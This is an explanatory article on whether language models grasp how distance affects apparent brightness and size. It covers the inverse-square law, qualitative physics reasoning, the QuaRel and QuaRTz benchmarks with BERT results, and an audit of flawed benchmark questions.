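# Do language models understand how distance affects apparent size and brightness?

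## How do brightness and apparent size depend on distance?

Light sources look dimmer and objects look smaller from farther away. People learn both facts long before they study physics, so questions about them are a simple test of whether a program understands the everyday world or only repeats sentences about it. For example, if two identical lamps burn on a dark street, one 10 metres from an observer and the other 30, which looks brighter?

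The nearer of two identical lamps looks brighter, but the question of which one looks brighter takes several steps to answer. Whoever answers has to read "identical" as meaning that both lamps give out the same amount of light, and notice that the question is about how bright the lamps look from one spot, not how much light they produce. They then have to know that a lamp looks dimmer from farther away, and apply this to the correct lamp. Without the word "identical", the question has no definite answer, because the far lamp might be a floodlight. Most people would still pick the nearer one, because they assume that only the distance differs, or that "other things" are "equal". Macmillan's astronomy textbook *Magnitude Scales* states this condition first: "All other things being equal, the closer of two identical stars appears brighter".

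A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) that developers train to predict text. During training, the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the values slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, and they often train the network further to answer questions. To write an answer, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. This process involves no direct observation of light, but the training text includes many remarks about faint distant stars, along with physics textbooks and their solved exercises. A correct answer about the two lamps could therefore come from a general grasp of the relation or from a close match to sentences in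 the training text. Telling these apart requires a precise account of the physics.

### Apparent brightness

In ordinary speech, "brightness" can refer to two quantities. Luminosity is the light a source gives out per second, and it doesn't depend on the observer's distance. Apparent brightness is how much of that light reaches each unit of area at the observer. The astronomer Ryden explains in *How Bright Is a Star?* that a telescope mirror with twice the area collects twice as much light from the same star. The total therefore depends on the instrument, and only the light per square metre describes the star as seen from Earth.

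The link between the two quantities is a piece of geometry. Picture a lamp at the centre of a hollow sphere of radius d. If the lamp shines equally in all directions and nothing absorbs the light on its way, then all the light that leaves the lamp in a second, L, lands on the inside of the sphere, however large the sphere is. The inside has an area of 4πd². Each square metre therefore receives

F = L / (4πd²)

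where F is the apparent brightness at distance d. A sphere with twice the radius has four times the area, and the same light has to cover it, so each square metre gets a quarter as much. This is the inverse-square law. A lamp that emits 10 watts of light (not one that draws 10 watts of electricity) delivers about 0.20 watts per square metre at 2 metres, 0.05 at 4 metres and 0.022 at 6 metres. On the dark street, the lamp at 30 metres looks nine times dimmer than its twin at 10.

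The geometry is the same for every kind of source. NASA's explainer *The Inverse Square Law* applies it to both a spacecraft's weak radio transmitter and a powerful star. But the law holds only if the light spreads out from the source and none is lost along the way. A laser pointer's narrow beam hardly spreads over the length of a room. Fog removes some of a lamp's light, so the lamp fades with distance faster than the law predicts. The law also treats the source as a point, which introduces an error of less than 1% once the source is smaller than about a fifth of its distance. For a round lamp 20 centimetres across, that means distances beyond about one metre.

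F depends on both L and d, so distance alone does not determine which of two sources looks brighter. A 10-watt source 2 metres away and a 40-watt source 4 metres away look equally bright, because the farther one has four times the output but spreads it over four times the area. Both deliver 0.20 watts per square metre. If the farther source were 50 watts, it would look brighter than the nearer one.

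The Sun and Sirius illustrate the same point on a larger scale. Bond, Schaefer and colleagues (2017), in *The Sirius System and its Astrophysical Puzzles*, adopt a luminosity of 24.74 times the Sun's for Sirius A, the main star of Sirius, which is the brightest star in the night sky. They put it 2.6 parsecs away, or about 8.6 light-years, which is some 540,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The extra distance weakens the light by a factor of 540,000 squared, about 290 billion, and the greater luminosity offsets only a factor of 25. The Sun should therefore look roughly 12 billion times brighter than Sirius. This agrees with the measured values Ryden gives, which are 1370 watts per square metre for the Sun and about a ten-millionth of a watt per square metre for Sirius. A solar panel would have to be ten kilometres on a side to light a 10-watt bulb with the energy of Sirius.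 If both stars were at the same distance, Sirius A would look 25 times brighter than the Sun. The Sun would look as bright as Sirius does now if it were about 1.7 light-years away.

The formula relates luminosity, distance and apparent brightness, so any one can be calculated from the other two. Astronomers mostly use it to find luminosity. A faint point of light may be a weak star nearby or a powerful one far away, so they need its distance as well as its apparent brightness. They measure the apparent brightness F, find the distance d from parallax (the small yearly shift in a star's position as the Earth circles the Sun) and compute the luminosity as L = 4πd²F.

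Astronomers also quote apparent brightness as a magnitude, a scale that comes from ancient Greek practice and gives brighter stars lower numbers. A difference of 5 magnitudes is a factor of 100 in apparent brightness, so one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. The Sun has magnitude −26.7, Sirius A −1.47, and the faintest stars visible to the naked eye about 6. The gap of 25.2 magnitudes between the Sun and Sirius A again gives a ratio of about 12 billion. Sirius A has a small companion star, Sirius B, of magnitude 8.44, which Bond and colleagues give as 9,200 times fainter. The two orbit each other and lie at practically the same distance from Earth, so distance explains none of that difference. Absolute magnitude describes a star's own output as the magnitude it would have from 10 parsecs away. Anyone who answers by matching words may get magnitudes backward, since the star with the "higher"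 magnitude looks dimmer.

### Apparent size

Apparent size is the angle that an object takes up in the observer's view. One line of sight runs from the eye to the top of a cat and another to its feet, and the angle between them is the cat's apparent height. Move the cat away and its actual height stays the same while the angle narrows. For an object of actual size D at distance d, seen face on, the exact angle is 2 arctan(D/2d). When the object is small compared with its distance, this is very nearly

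θ ≈ D / d

in radians, where one radian is about 57 degrees. A cat 30 centimetres tall and 3 metres away takes up 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. At 6 metres it takes up half of that. The approximation only begins to slip at very close range: with the cat 30 centimetres from the observer's eye, D/d gives 57 degrees and the exact formula 53.

Apparent size also depends on two quantities, actual size and distance. A horse 1.5 metres tall, standing 15 metres away, takes up the same 5.7 degrees as the cat at 3 metres. The best-known example of such a match is the Sun and the Moon. The Sun's diameter is about 400 times the Moon's, and the Sun is also roughly 400 times as far away, so both take up about half a degree. The Moon's distance varies, and its apparent width ranges from 29 to 34 sixtieths of a degree, while the Sun's stays between 31 and 33. The Moon can therefore look larger or smaller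 than the Sun, so it covers the Sun completely in some eclipses and leaves a bright ring in others. Although the two look about the same size, the Sun is about 400,000 times as bright as the full Moon.

Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, and apparent brightness to the square of distance, so two questions worded almost alike can have opposite answers. A tower three times as tall as another and twice as far away looks taller, because its apparent height is 3/2 = 1.5 times the other's. A lamp with three times the output of another and twice as far away looks dimmer, because its apparent brightness is 3/4 = 0.75 times the other's. Someone who only checks that three is more than two will get the towers right but the lamps wrong.

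A large illuminated shop sign does not look dimmer as a pedestrian backs away from it. At twice the distance, a quarter of the light reaches the eye, as the inverse-square law predicts. But the sign also appears half as wide and half as tall, so that light comes from a quarter of the visible area. The light per unit of visible area, which astronomers call surface brightness, stays the same. This holds for as long as the eye can make out the sign as a surface. The eye's limit is about a sixtieth of a degree, which is the apparent size of a bulb 3 centimetres across at around 100 metres. Beyond that distance, the bulb looks like a point that gets fainter as the observer moves away.

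So "Does the sign look dimmer from across the street?" has two defensible answers, depending on whether it refers to the total light or the light from each patch of the sign, and whoever wrote a test may have thought of only one. The distinction also matters for stars. Based on the luminosity and radius that Bond and colleagues adopt, each square metre of Sirius A radiates about eight times as much as a square metre of the Sun. Sirius has a higher luminosity and surface brightness than the Sun, but the Sun's apparent brightness is 12 billion times greater.

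### Five levels of grasp

A person or a program can answer the lamp question correctly for good or poor reasons, so it helps to separate five abilities, ordered roughly from those that memory alone could supply to those it could not. Not everyone acquires them in this order. A child who cannot state any rule still knows that a lantern looks dimmer as somebody carries it away, while a pocket calculator with the formula typed in gets every number right but cannot follow a story.

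Level 1 tests whether a model can state the rule. The question is "How does a lamp's apparent brightness depend on distance?", and the correct answer is that it falls with the square of the distance. Physics textbooks and encyclopaedias all state this rule, so a correct answer shows that a model can reproduce it, but not whether the model can apply it. Failure would be stronger evidence of poor understanding in a model than in a person, since many people judge the brightness of lamps well without having heard of the inverse-square law.

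At level 2, a model has to get the direction of the change right in a new story. For example, Mira carries a lantern from the porch to the far end of the orchard. Does it look brighter or dimmer to her brother on the porch? The model doesn't need a formula to answer. A qualitative relation, a rule that gives only a direction, is enough, such as "farther means dimmer". A new story gives some protection against contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. It doesn't protect against guessing, which succeeds half the time when there are two options, so it helps to add a flipped question. In the flipped version, Mira carries the lantern from the orchard back to the porch, and the correct answer is "brighter". A program that always answers "dimmer" gets exactly one of the pair right, and a program that guesses gets both right only a quarter of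 the time. But a program could get a perfect score on such pairs just by learning that "far" often appears with "dim" in ordinary prose, and "near" with "bright".

Level 3 questions require the model to weigh distance against size or luminosity. They might compare a candle across the table with a lighthouse a few hundred metres away, or a toy car at an observer's feet with a lorry parked down the road. The useful questions are those in which the nearer object does not look brighter or larger, because a model that relies on distance alone will get them wrong. Others leave out a fact that the answer depends on, and the correct response is that nobody can tell. The Sun and Sirius make a poor question because any astronomy primer contains the answer. Success with unfamiliar pairs would show that both quantities affect the model's answer, but not that they do so in the right proportion. Comparing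 the plain ratios is enough for many such questions, but it wrongly predicts that a lamp with three times the output of another will look brighter at twice the distance.

That case belongs to level 4, getting the numbers right, which includes calculating how much brighter one lamp is than another, or how far back the stronger lamp must go before the two match. Correct answers over a wide range of values rule out the possibility that the model is using the shortcut or knows only the direction of the effect. But a student can also get these answers by recognising the type of exercise, copying down F = L/(4πd²) and doing the arithmetic, and textbooks contain many such exercises with solutions. A model could solve them all and still fail to apply the law when it is needed in a story about a camping lantern that contains neither the word "luminosity" nor any figures.

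For level 5, the model has to apply the rule correctly in an unfamiliar or altered world. Suppose that light could spread only within a flat sheet. At distance d, a lamp's light would be spread around a circle of circumference 2πd instead of over a sphere, so its apparent brightness would be L/(2πd), and a lamp twice as far away would look half as bright. Apparent size would still be D/d. A correct answer therefore has to change the rule for brightness but keep the rule for size, and the remembered "a quarter as bright" is wrong. A question that changes a familiar fact or law in this way is called a counterfactual test. Success would be good evidence that the model's answer follows from the stated conditions and not only from a stored sentence. The evidence would be stronger if the model also answered correctly under several other alterations, because physics teachers have written about flat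 worlds too, and the model may have learned the answer from them. Success would still leave open whether the model reasons in the same way about an ordinary lamp, where it can give the correct answer from memory.

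## How did earlier systems answer questions about these relations?

Decades before large language models, researchers tried to give computers knowledge of everyday physics by writing it down. In his 1978 "Naive Physics Manifesto", Pat Hayes, a computer scientist at the University of Essex, proposed a formal theory of what ordinary people know about the physical world, such as how liquids behave, what keeps an object from falling and how a push moves things. He called this knowledge naive physics because people pick it up without being taught. The theory was to cover all everyday phenomena in a single framework, preferably first-order logic, a notation with exact rules for what follows from what. A committee would divide the topics among its members. Hayes wanted them to put off writing programs because researchers too easily take a working program as proof that its picture of the world is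 correct.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had been arguing for something similar. In a July 1978 letter to Hayes, kept in an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory (SAILDART, 1978), he agreed with the manifesto's general trend and pointed out that one of his own papers had made some of the same points. But the committee never met, and nobody wrote the full theory.

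### Reasoning without numbers

In *Qualitative Process Theory*, Kenneth Forbus (1984) took up the part of naive physics that deals with change. He started from the fact that people reach sound conclusions from very little information. For example, people can work out that water heated in a sealed container may boil, and that the container may then explode, without knowing any temperatures or pressures. Forbus wanted a notation that would let a program draw the same conclusions.

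In this notation, a quantity has an amount and a derivative, which is the rate at which the amount is changing. The program can use just the sign of the derivative (1 if the quantity is rising, −1 if it is falling and 0 if it is steady), and instead of a number for the amount, it stores only how the amount compares with other values that matter. Forbus gives the example of a pan of water on a stove. If the temperature is known to be between 70 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit, raising the upper limit to 85 changes nothing, because the water is still just heating up. Raising it to 220 adds the possibility that the water is boiling, so the boiling point is a value worth storing. For a light bulb seen from farther and farther away, one such value would be the apparent size at which it shrinks to a point.

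The central idea for questions about distance is qualitative proportionality. Forbus calls one quantity qualitatively proportional to another if some function determines the first, and that function always increases when the second increases. The function may depend on other quantities too. The level of water in a cup, for instance, is qualitatively proportional to the amount of water in it. If the function always decreases instead, the two quantities move in opposite directions. Forbus wrote these relations with a modified proportionality sign, and later researchers shortened them to q+ and q−. With the influencing quantity first, the facts about lamps and cats become

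q−(distance, apparent brightness)
q+(luminosity, apparent brightness)
q−(distance, apparent size)
q+(actual size, apparent size)

Suppose Mira carries a lantern away from her brother on the porch. Her walking increases the lantern's distance from him, so the derivative of distance is 1. Apparent brightness depends on distance through q−, so its derivative is −1. Nothing acts on the lantern's luminosity, and Forbus assumes that every change comes directly or indirectly from some physical process, so the derivative of luminosity is 0. The program can therefore separate the two meanings of "brightness" without any arithmetic, concluding that the lantern looks dimmer but gives out as much light as before.

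Forbus stresses how little information a qualitative proportionality carries. The statement about the cup would be true if the level equalled the amount of water, the square of the amount, or the amount multiplied by the temperature. Likewise, q−(distance, apparent brightness) is true of the inverse-square law, a lamp in fog and a lamp in the flat world. The notation also does not show that apparent brightness falls faster with distance than apparent size does.

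This causes no problem as long as only one thing changes. Suppose Mira turns up the flame as she walks. The higher luminosity makes the lantern look brighter, and the greater distance makes it look dimmer. Forbus works through a case like this, in which one quantity rises with a second and falls with a third, and both of these are rising. The theory doesn't determine whether the first quantity rises or falls, because it contains nothing about the relative strength of the two influences. If the third quantity stays constant, the theory implies that the first rises.

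Without further information, "cannot tell" is the right answer about Mira's lantern, even for a person. But if somebody adds that the flame's output tripled while the distance doubled, a person who knows the formula can calculate that the lantern looks dimmer, while the qualitative theory still doesn't determine the answer. Forbus expected this, and designed the theory as a base to which others could add more precise knowledge without having to withdraw earlier conclusions.

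Forbus also insisted that the relations run in one direction, from cause to effect. Newton's law F = ma can be rearranged to give any of its three quantities, but pushing an object changes its acceleration and not its mass. He therefore wrote that acceleration depends on force and mass, and ruled out also writing that force or mass depends on acceleration. By the same reasoning, a lamp's apparent brightness depends on its distance and not the reverse, because dimming the lamp makes it look fainter without moving it.

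By 1984 Forbus had programmed the basic deductions, though he warned readers that his worked examples were not the output of a running program. He recalls in *QP Theory 12yr retrospective* that the paper was one half of his doctoral thesis and that the other half described the algorithms. The larger obstacle for anyone who wanted to ask such a program about a lantern was that it couldn't read English. Somebody had to read the story, decide which quantities it was about and type them in as symbols.

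### From a story to a logical form

More than thirty years later, Tafjord, Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI worked on this translation step. For *QUAREL* (2018), they collected 2,771 short story questions, each with two possible answers, about relations between 19 kinds of quantity. About half the questions concern friction and its effects on things like speed and heat. The others cover 14 further quantities. Some of these questions relate distance to brightness, apparent size or loudness.

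Paid online workers wrote the questions. Each worker received one relation in plain English, such as the rule that an object travels more slowly over a surface with more friction. The worker then chose two objects, people or situations to compare and made up a story. Tafjord and colleagues encouraged the workers to be imaginative, and their wording varies widely. Some called a smoother surface "slicker", while others wrote that it was "easier on my feet". The questions average 37 words, and the longest has 112.

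Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, displays many of the questions. In one, Jane walks 500 feet from her house, and the reader has to say whether the house will look bigger or smaller. In another, a train horn is extremely loud close by, and the reader has to say how it sounds from farther away. In others, the reader has to infer distance. For example, a man on his porch hears two gunshots, one more clearly than the other, and the reader has to say which hunter is closer.

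Every question comes with a logical form, a translation into symbols from which a program can derive the answer. It treats the question as a comparison of two situations, which Tafjord and colleagues call "worlds". The expression qrel(property, direction, world) means that the property is higher or lower in that world than in the other one. For each question, three workers answered simple follow-up questions, such as which property the answer options were about and whether it was higher or lower in the correct answer. The researchers worked out the logical form from these replies, so the workers never had to learn the notation.

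One of the questions on Hugging Face is about two helicopters of the same make and model flying overhead. The lights on one look much brighter than the lights on the other, and the reader has to say whether this is because (A) it is closer or (B) it is farther away. World 1 is the helicopter with the bright lights, and world 2 is the one with the dim lights. The logical form is

qrel(brightness, higher, world1) → qrel(distance, lower, world1) ; qrel(distance, lower, world2)

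The part before the arrow is what the story states, and the two parts after it are the answer options. Option B, "it's farther away", refers to the bright helicopter, but it appears in the form as the dim helicopter being closer, which means the same thing when there are only two helicopters. A small logical inference program then takes the following steps.

1. The story gives qrel(brightness, higher, world1): the lights look brighter in world 1.
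2. The hand-written background knowledge contains the relation q− between distance and brightness.
3. A general rule states that if a property is higher in one world, any property linked to it by q− is higher in the other world. Distance is therefore higher in world 2.
4. There are only two worlds, so distance is lower in world 1.
5. This matches option A and contradicts option B, so the answer is A.

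The two worlds can also be one object at two times. Suppose that a sailor in a boat watches a lighthouse while sailing out to sea, and the question is whether its light looks (A) brighter or (B) dimmer than it did near the harbour. World 1 is the view from the open sea and world 2 the view from near the harbour. The form is

qrel(distance, higher, world1) → qrel(brightness, higher, world1) ; qrel(brightness, lower, world1)

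Distance is higher in world 1, so by the rule for q−, brightness is higher in world 2. Brightness is therefore lower in world 1, and the answer is B. These steps don't refer to the lighthouse, the boat or the sea, so the program would go through the same steps for a street lamp and a bicycle.

The lighthouse derivation runs from cause to effect, as Forbus required. The helicopter derivation runs from effect back to cause, which is safe only if nothing else could have made the lights look brighter. The words "same make and model" mean that the two sets of lights are alike, but the logical form doesn't represent this information. Deleting that sentence would not change the form, the program's answer, or its confidence. The assumption that other things are equal is built into the notation, so the program never checks it.

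A second type of form deals with stories that describe each situation separately, without comparing them directly. For these, Tafjord and colleagues use qval(property, value, world), where the value is "high" or "low". In a question on Hugging Face, Kara passes a building with a fire in its courtyard and sees lantern light among the trees a good half mile away. The form gives the lantern a high distance and the fire a low one, and the program derives that the lantern looks less bright. That is correct, but the form omits the fact that a lantern also gives out less light than a fire. If Kara were holding the lantern and a whole forest were burning half a mile away, the same kind of form would lead the program to conclude that the forest fire looks dimmer than the lantern. Of the 2,771 questions, 2,048 have the first type of form and 723 the second. In both types, the story supplies values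 for only one property, so neither can represent a trade-off between distance and luminosity. The whole collection does not go beyond level 2 of the five levels of grasp, which is the direction of a change in a new story.

### Most mistakes were about who is who

Tafjord and colleagues tried several kinds of program on the questions. They used 1,941 questions for training, 278 for development (comparing versions and studying errors) and 552 for the final test. Guessing would get 50% of the questions right, and scores on the full test set have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

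| Program | How it picks an answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for a sentence in a large text collection that resembles the question plus one answer | 48.6% |
| Word association | Picks the answer whose words most often occur near the question's words | 50.5% |
| Neural network, no logical form | Predicts A or B directly | 53.1% |
| Neural parser | Translates the question into a logical form, then derives the answer | 56.1% |
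| Neural parser with the two situations marked | The same, after replacing each mention of a situation with a label | 68.7% |

A person who answered the development questions got 96.4% right. Tafjord and colleagues attributed the few wrong answers to errors and ambiguities in the questions.

The search program had 280 gigabytes of text to search, but the stories were new, so no sentence in the collection answered the questions about them. Word association measures how much more often two phrases occur together than they would by chance. For phrases x and y, the measure is log[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))], where p(x, y) is how often they occur together and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs at all. It is zero if the phrases are unrelated. The measure can help with questions such as whether something moves faster on ice or on gravel, since "faster" and "ice" often appear together. But it can't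 track which object a word describes. "The first lamp looks brighter than the second, so the first is closer" and "The first lamp looks brighter than the second, so the second is closer" contain almost the same words, but only the first is sound reasoning.

The researchers also tried the traditional approach for the friction questions, writing a parser (a program that turns sentences into structured notation) with 142 rules for this subject. They wrote it over several days, before collecting any data. It couldn't parse 66% of the questions because the workers used words that the rules didn't include. With those questions counted as half right, it scored 57.7% on the friction part of the test. Of the questions it could parse, it answered roughly 70% correctly, so its main weakness was vocabulary.

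The neural parser learns the vocabulary from examples. It builds a logical form one decision at a time, choosing first the type of form, then the property in the story, then "higher" or "lower", and so on. A grammar limits each choice, so the result is always a valid form. The parser still scored only 56.1%. Tafjord and colleagues examined its errors on the development questions and found that about 70% involved the wrong world and only about 25% the wrong property.

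If the parser assigns a property to the wrong world, the system can answer incorrectly even when its physics is right. In the helicopter question, the parser might recognize that the story is about brightness and distance and translate both answers correctly, but attach the bright lights to world 2. The story part then becomes qrel(brightness, higher, world2). The inference program correctly applies the rule for q−, concludes that the helicopter in world 2 is closer, and picks option B, which is wrong.

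Mistakes of this kind lower a program's score more than guessing does. A guess is right half the time, but a program that swaps the two situations once gets the opposite of the correct answer. The parser's scores support this. It produced exactly the right form for 32.2% of the test questions. If its other forms had led to the correct answer half the time, its total would have been about 66%. Its total was 56.1%, so they can have led to the correct answer only about 35% of the time.

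Situations are harder to learn than properties because they change with every story. The parser can learn from many examples that "faster", "speeds" and "moves rapidly" all refer to speed, but training on carpets and gravel roads doesn't teach it that the next story will compare a wet tennis court with a dry one. Workers also used different words for the same situation within a single question, such as "grass" in one sentence and a man mowing his yard in another. Once the parser has identified the two situations, it also has to label them consistently throughout the story and both answers.

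So Tafjord and colleagues trained a second network to find the phrases that refer to the situations. A simple procedure then sorts the phrases into two groups, mainly by how similar their spelling is, and replaces them with labels. A question about a ball that rolls further on wood than on carpet becomes one about a ball that rolls further on WORLD1 than on WORLD2. This change raised the parser's score by more than 12 points, to 68.7%, and the share of exactly correct forms from 32.2% to 43.8%. The researchers had added no physics, so the gain came from keeping better track of which situation each phrase referred to, which supports their diagnosis of the errors.

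The physics could hardly have been the main source of error, because people had written it into the system by hand. One line of background knowledge gave the relation between distance and brightness, and the inference rules were ordinary logic. The neural network only had to read the story. A high score would have shown that it read well, but not whether it represented the fact that lamps look dimmer from farther away.

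In principle, this division of labour made new relations easy to add, because someone could write one more line and leave the rest alone. But the parser also had to recognise the new property in a story, which normally required training examples. Tafjord and colleagues tested a version that did without them. They removed every question about one property, trained the parser on the others, and gave it only a short list of words for the missing property, such as "speed", "velocity" and "fast". The parser matched words in the question to the list by comparing numerical representations of their meanings. Averaged over the properties, it produced exactly the right form for 25.7% of the questions and answered 59.5% correctly, which is better than guessing but too low to rely on.

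The parser had two other limits that matter for questions about lamps. It handled numbers badly, because whether a value such as "10 mph" counts as high or low depends on what the story compares it with. Similarly, a lamp ten metres away counts as near if the other lamp is at 30 metres but far if the other is at two. The parser also had trouble when a story named neither property outright. To decide whether gravel or blacktop is the better surface for a race, a program must first infer that a race is about speed.

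### Rules in English, and questions turned around

A year later, in *QUARTZ*, the group (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) replaced the hand-written relations with 400 ordinary English sentences of background knowledge, which they found by searching a large body of text for words like "increase" and "faster". Online workers then wrote the 3,864 questions in the QuaRTz dataset, each of which applies one of the sentences to a particular situation. According to one sentence, bigger stars produce more energy, so their surfaces are hotter. In the matching question, Jan compares a small star with the larger Sun and has to decide whether the Sun puts out more or less heat. This relation links a star's size to its output and does not involve distance.

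A system could answer many such questions by matching words, because most workers kept the direction of the sentence they were given. If it stated that more of one thing means more of another, they asked about more. To counter this, Tafjord and colleagues had a second group of workers write a flipped version of every question. "More rain causes wetter land or drier land?" became "Less rain causes wetter land or drier land?" Half of the 3,864 questions are flipped. All questions based on the same sentence went into the same part of the data, so no test sentence appeared in training.

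The systems were versions of BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting words hidden in a text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular task. Tafjord and colleagues compared versions fine-tuned in different ways, with and without a relevant sentence from the 400.

| Version of BERT | All questions | Original | Flipped |
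|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on general science questions | 54.6% | 76.0% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuned on QuaRTz, with a rule found by search | 64.4% | 66.3% | 62.5% |
| Fine-tuned on reading exams and QuaRTz, no rule | 68.8% | 70.4% | 67.1% |
| Fine-tuned on reading exams and QuaRTz, with a rule found by search | 73.7% | 77.3% | 70.2% |
| Fine-tuned on reading exams and QuaRTz, with the right rule supplied | 79.8% | 82.1% | 77.6% |

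The version of BERT trained on science questions got 76.0% of the original questions right but only 33.2% of the flipped ones. Without the flipped questions, it would have looked fairly competent. Greater difficulty alone would only pull the score down towards 50%, the level expected from guessing, so a score well below that means the system favoured the wrong answers. BERT probably chose mostly the answer associated with the topic and gave too little weight to the word that had changed. For example, rain is associated with wet land, so it would answer "wetter" whether the question was about more rain or less.

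On these figures, BERT gave about 109 correct answers out of 200 for every 100 pairs of an original question and its flipped version. A program that ignored the change and chose the same answer both times would get exactly 100 right. BERT could have answered both questions correctly in at most 33 of every 100 pairs. The scores rule out a steady grasp of the relations, but they don't show which words BERT relied on in any particular question.

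When Tafjord and colleagues trained BERT only on the workers' original questions, which reversed the direction of the rule just 10% of the time, it did worse than chance on the flipped questions. When they trained it on equal numbers of both, the gap in accuracy between the two kinds almost closed. The version in the second row of the table scored 66.3% on the originals and 62.5% on the flipped questions. The researchers took this as evidence that a model can learn to reverse a relation. Certainly, a model that ignored the word "less" could no longer do well in training once the questions were balanced.

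That doesn't show that BERT reasoned from the rule. It might have learned from ordinary prose that "less rain" goes with "dry", just as "far" goes with "dim". Tafjord and colleagues describe a variation that is harder to pass by word association. A system is given the rule that taller people are stronger and told that Sue is shorter than Joe. It has to answer "weaker" if the question is about Sue and "stronger" if it is about Joe. Only the person asked about changes, so the system has to keep track of who is who, which was the main difficulty for the parsers of 2018.

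BERT had nonetheless learned something from its earlier training, since the version that received no rule still scored 68.8% on test questions whose rules it had not seen in fine-tuning. To check for accidental patterns in the data, the researchers rebalanced the questions and also split them in other ways so that the training and test topics did not overlap. The scores stayed about the same. A person could read the relation between distance and brightness in the earlier parsers' files, but nobody could point to a corresponding line in BERT, so its answers were the only evidence that it knew a relation.

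The best complete system had to find the relevant sentence among the 400 and then apply it. It scored 73.7%, while people given the right sentence averaged 95.0% on a sample of 100 questions. Part of the difference came from search, since the score rose by about 6 points, to 79.8%, when the researchers supplied the right sentence. That was still about 15 points below the human average. Fine-tuning the complete system on a collection of reading exams before QuaRTz raised its score from 64.4% to 73.7%. Tafjord and colleagues suspect that the exams taught BERT something about multiple-choice questions in general. Some of the improvement may therefore have had little to do with physical relations.

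The remaining difficulty was mostly that the rules and stories were worded differently. In a sample of 100 questions, the researchers found that about 68% used a different comparative from the rule, such as "higher" where the rule had "increased altitude". About 35% needed some everyday knowledge to connect the two. A question might require applying a rule about higher temperatures to a house with a broken air conditioner, or a rule about rougher surfaces to a choice between notebook paper and sandpaper. To apply a rule about letting in more light to a question about getting a better picture, BERT had to use the fact that a camera needs light, which neither the rule nor the question mentioned. About 26% of the questions mentioned both of the situations they compared, and 11% required comparing numbers.

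## Are the test questions sound, and how well do people answer them?

A test score shows how often a program agrees with the answer key, so it measures a grasp of physics only if the key is right and the story contains enough information to determine the answer. Of the early tests, QuaRel is closest to the examples of the lamp on the street and the cat in the distance, so its questions are worth checking one by one.

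In a sample of 282 QuaRel questions on Hugging Face, 13 relate distance to brightness, 18 to apparent size and 13 to loudness. If the sample is typical, the full set of 2,771 questions has very roughly 130 about brightness, 180 about apparent size and 130 about loudness. Tafjord and colleagues report scores for the whole set and for the friction questions, but not for brightness or apparent size alone, so a program could have failed every brightness question without much effect on its published score.

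### What the stories leave out

In one question, a cat stands farther from Jimbo than a mouse does, and the reader has to say which animal seems smaller to him. The expected answer is the cat. Apparent size is roughly actual size divided by distance, so if the cat is 30 centimetres tall and the mouse 5, the cat seems smaller only if it is more than six times as far away. If the mouse is 2 metres from Jimbo, the cat would have to be more than 12 metres away. At 3 metres, the cat would still be farther away than the mouse, but it would look four times as tall.

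In another question, Mike stands closer to a flashlight than to a lamp, and the expected answer is that the flashlight seems brighter. But the story doesn't include how much light either one gives out. If the lamp sends ten times as much light towards Mike as the flashlight does, the flashlight looks brighter only when the lamp is more than √10, or about 3.2, times as far away. Direction matters too, because a flashlight shines in a beam and Mike may be standing behind it.

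A third question is poorly worded. Marley's friend looks tiny from across the street, and when the friend walks over, Marley sees that the friend "is" larger. The logical form uses the property apparentSize, which makes it clear that apparent size is meant. But the reader sees only the English, which taken literally means that the friend grew.

Some expected answers are false. In a question near the end of the training set on Hugging Face, the stars are very bright tonight but were very dim three months ago, and the expected answer is that they are now closer. In three months the Earth moves about 1.4 times its distance from the Sun. Sirius is 540,000 times as far away as the Sun, so the Earth's movement changes its apparent brightness by less than a thousandth of one per cent. Haze or moonlight would explain the difference, but neither is among the options. Another question starts from the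 claim that Saturn appears smaller than Mars. Both look like points to the naked eye, but Saturn usually takes up the larger angle because it is almost 18 times as wide as Mars and usually less than 18 times as far from Earth.

Question writers can easily avoid these problems by using one object at two distances, so that its size and light output stay the same. For example, the Sun looks larger from Venus than from Jupiter, and a tower looks bigger to Ken, who is standing near it, than to Allie, who is photographing him from farther away. They can also state what is equal. In a question from another Hugging Face sample, the reader holds a candle and sees an "identical" one in a neighbour's window. A question about acceleration includes the condition "If everything else about the car is the same".

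Questions that compare different objects can also work if the facts support the expected answer. In one question, readers are told that the Sun is much closer than the stars and have to say whether the stars appear brighter or dimmer. "Dimmer" is right, because no star emits nearly enough extra light to make up for its greater distance. A question about the Moon is even better, because readers are told that the Moon is smaller than the stars before they have to explain why it appears larger.

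On a fairly lenient count, 21 of the 31 questions on brightness and apparent size are sound. Seventeen involve one object at two distances, and all of these are sound except the ones about Marley's friend and the brighter stars. One question about identical candles is also sound. The other 13 compare different things. Five of these are sound because they rely on true facts about the Sun, Moon, planets and stars, but the other eight are flawed. In one, the expected answer is that a large black tyre must be "close" because a white one is small. In another, it is that a truck must be farther away than a car because its headlights are fainter. For some of the eight, the expected answer is still probably right. For example, Caleb stands right in front of a restaurant, so it probably does look larger to him than a car dealership down the road.

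The loudness questions have the same weakness. In one, a man is shouting in a park when a breeze gets up and the rustling of a nearby tree drowns him out. The expected explanation is that the tree is closer. But the tree was just as close before the breeze, when the man was audible, and only the amount of noise it made changed.

### One rule is enough

A program that read every story perfectly but knew only that nearer things look brighter and larger and sound louder would correctly answer 43 of the 44 questions in the sample, even with no idea that lamps differ in output or animals in size. The exception is a question about a race in which a red car is far ahead of a blue car. The reader has to say which car appears smaller and more distant, but the story doesn't mention where the observer is. The expected answer is the blue car, which is right for someone watching from the finish line and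 wrong for someone at the start.

The program's ignorance would not lower its score. It would even have an advantage over an astronomer, who might hesitate over the stars that came closer. So a program could answer all these questions correctly without distinguishing luminosity from apparent brightness at all.

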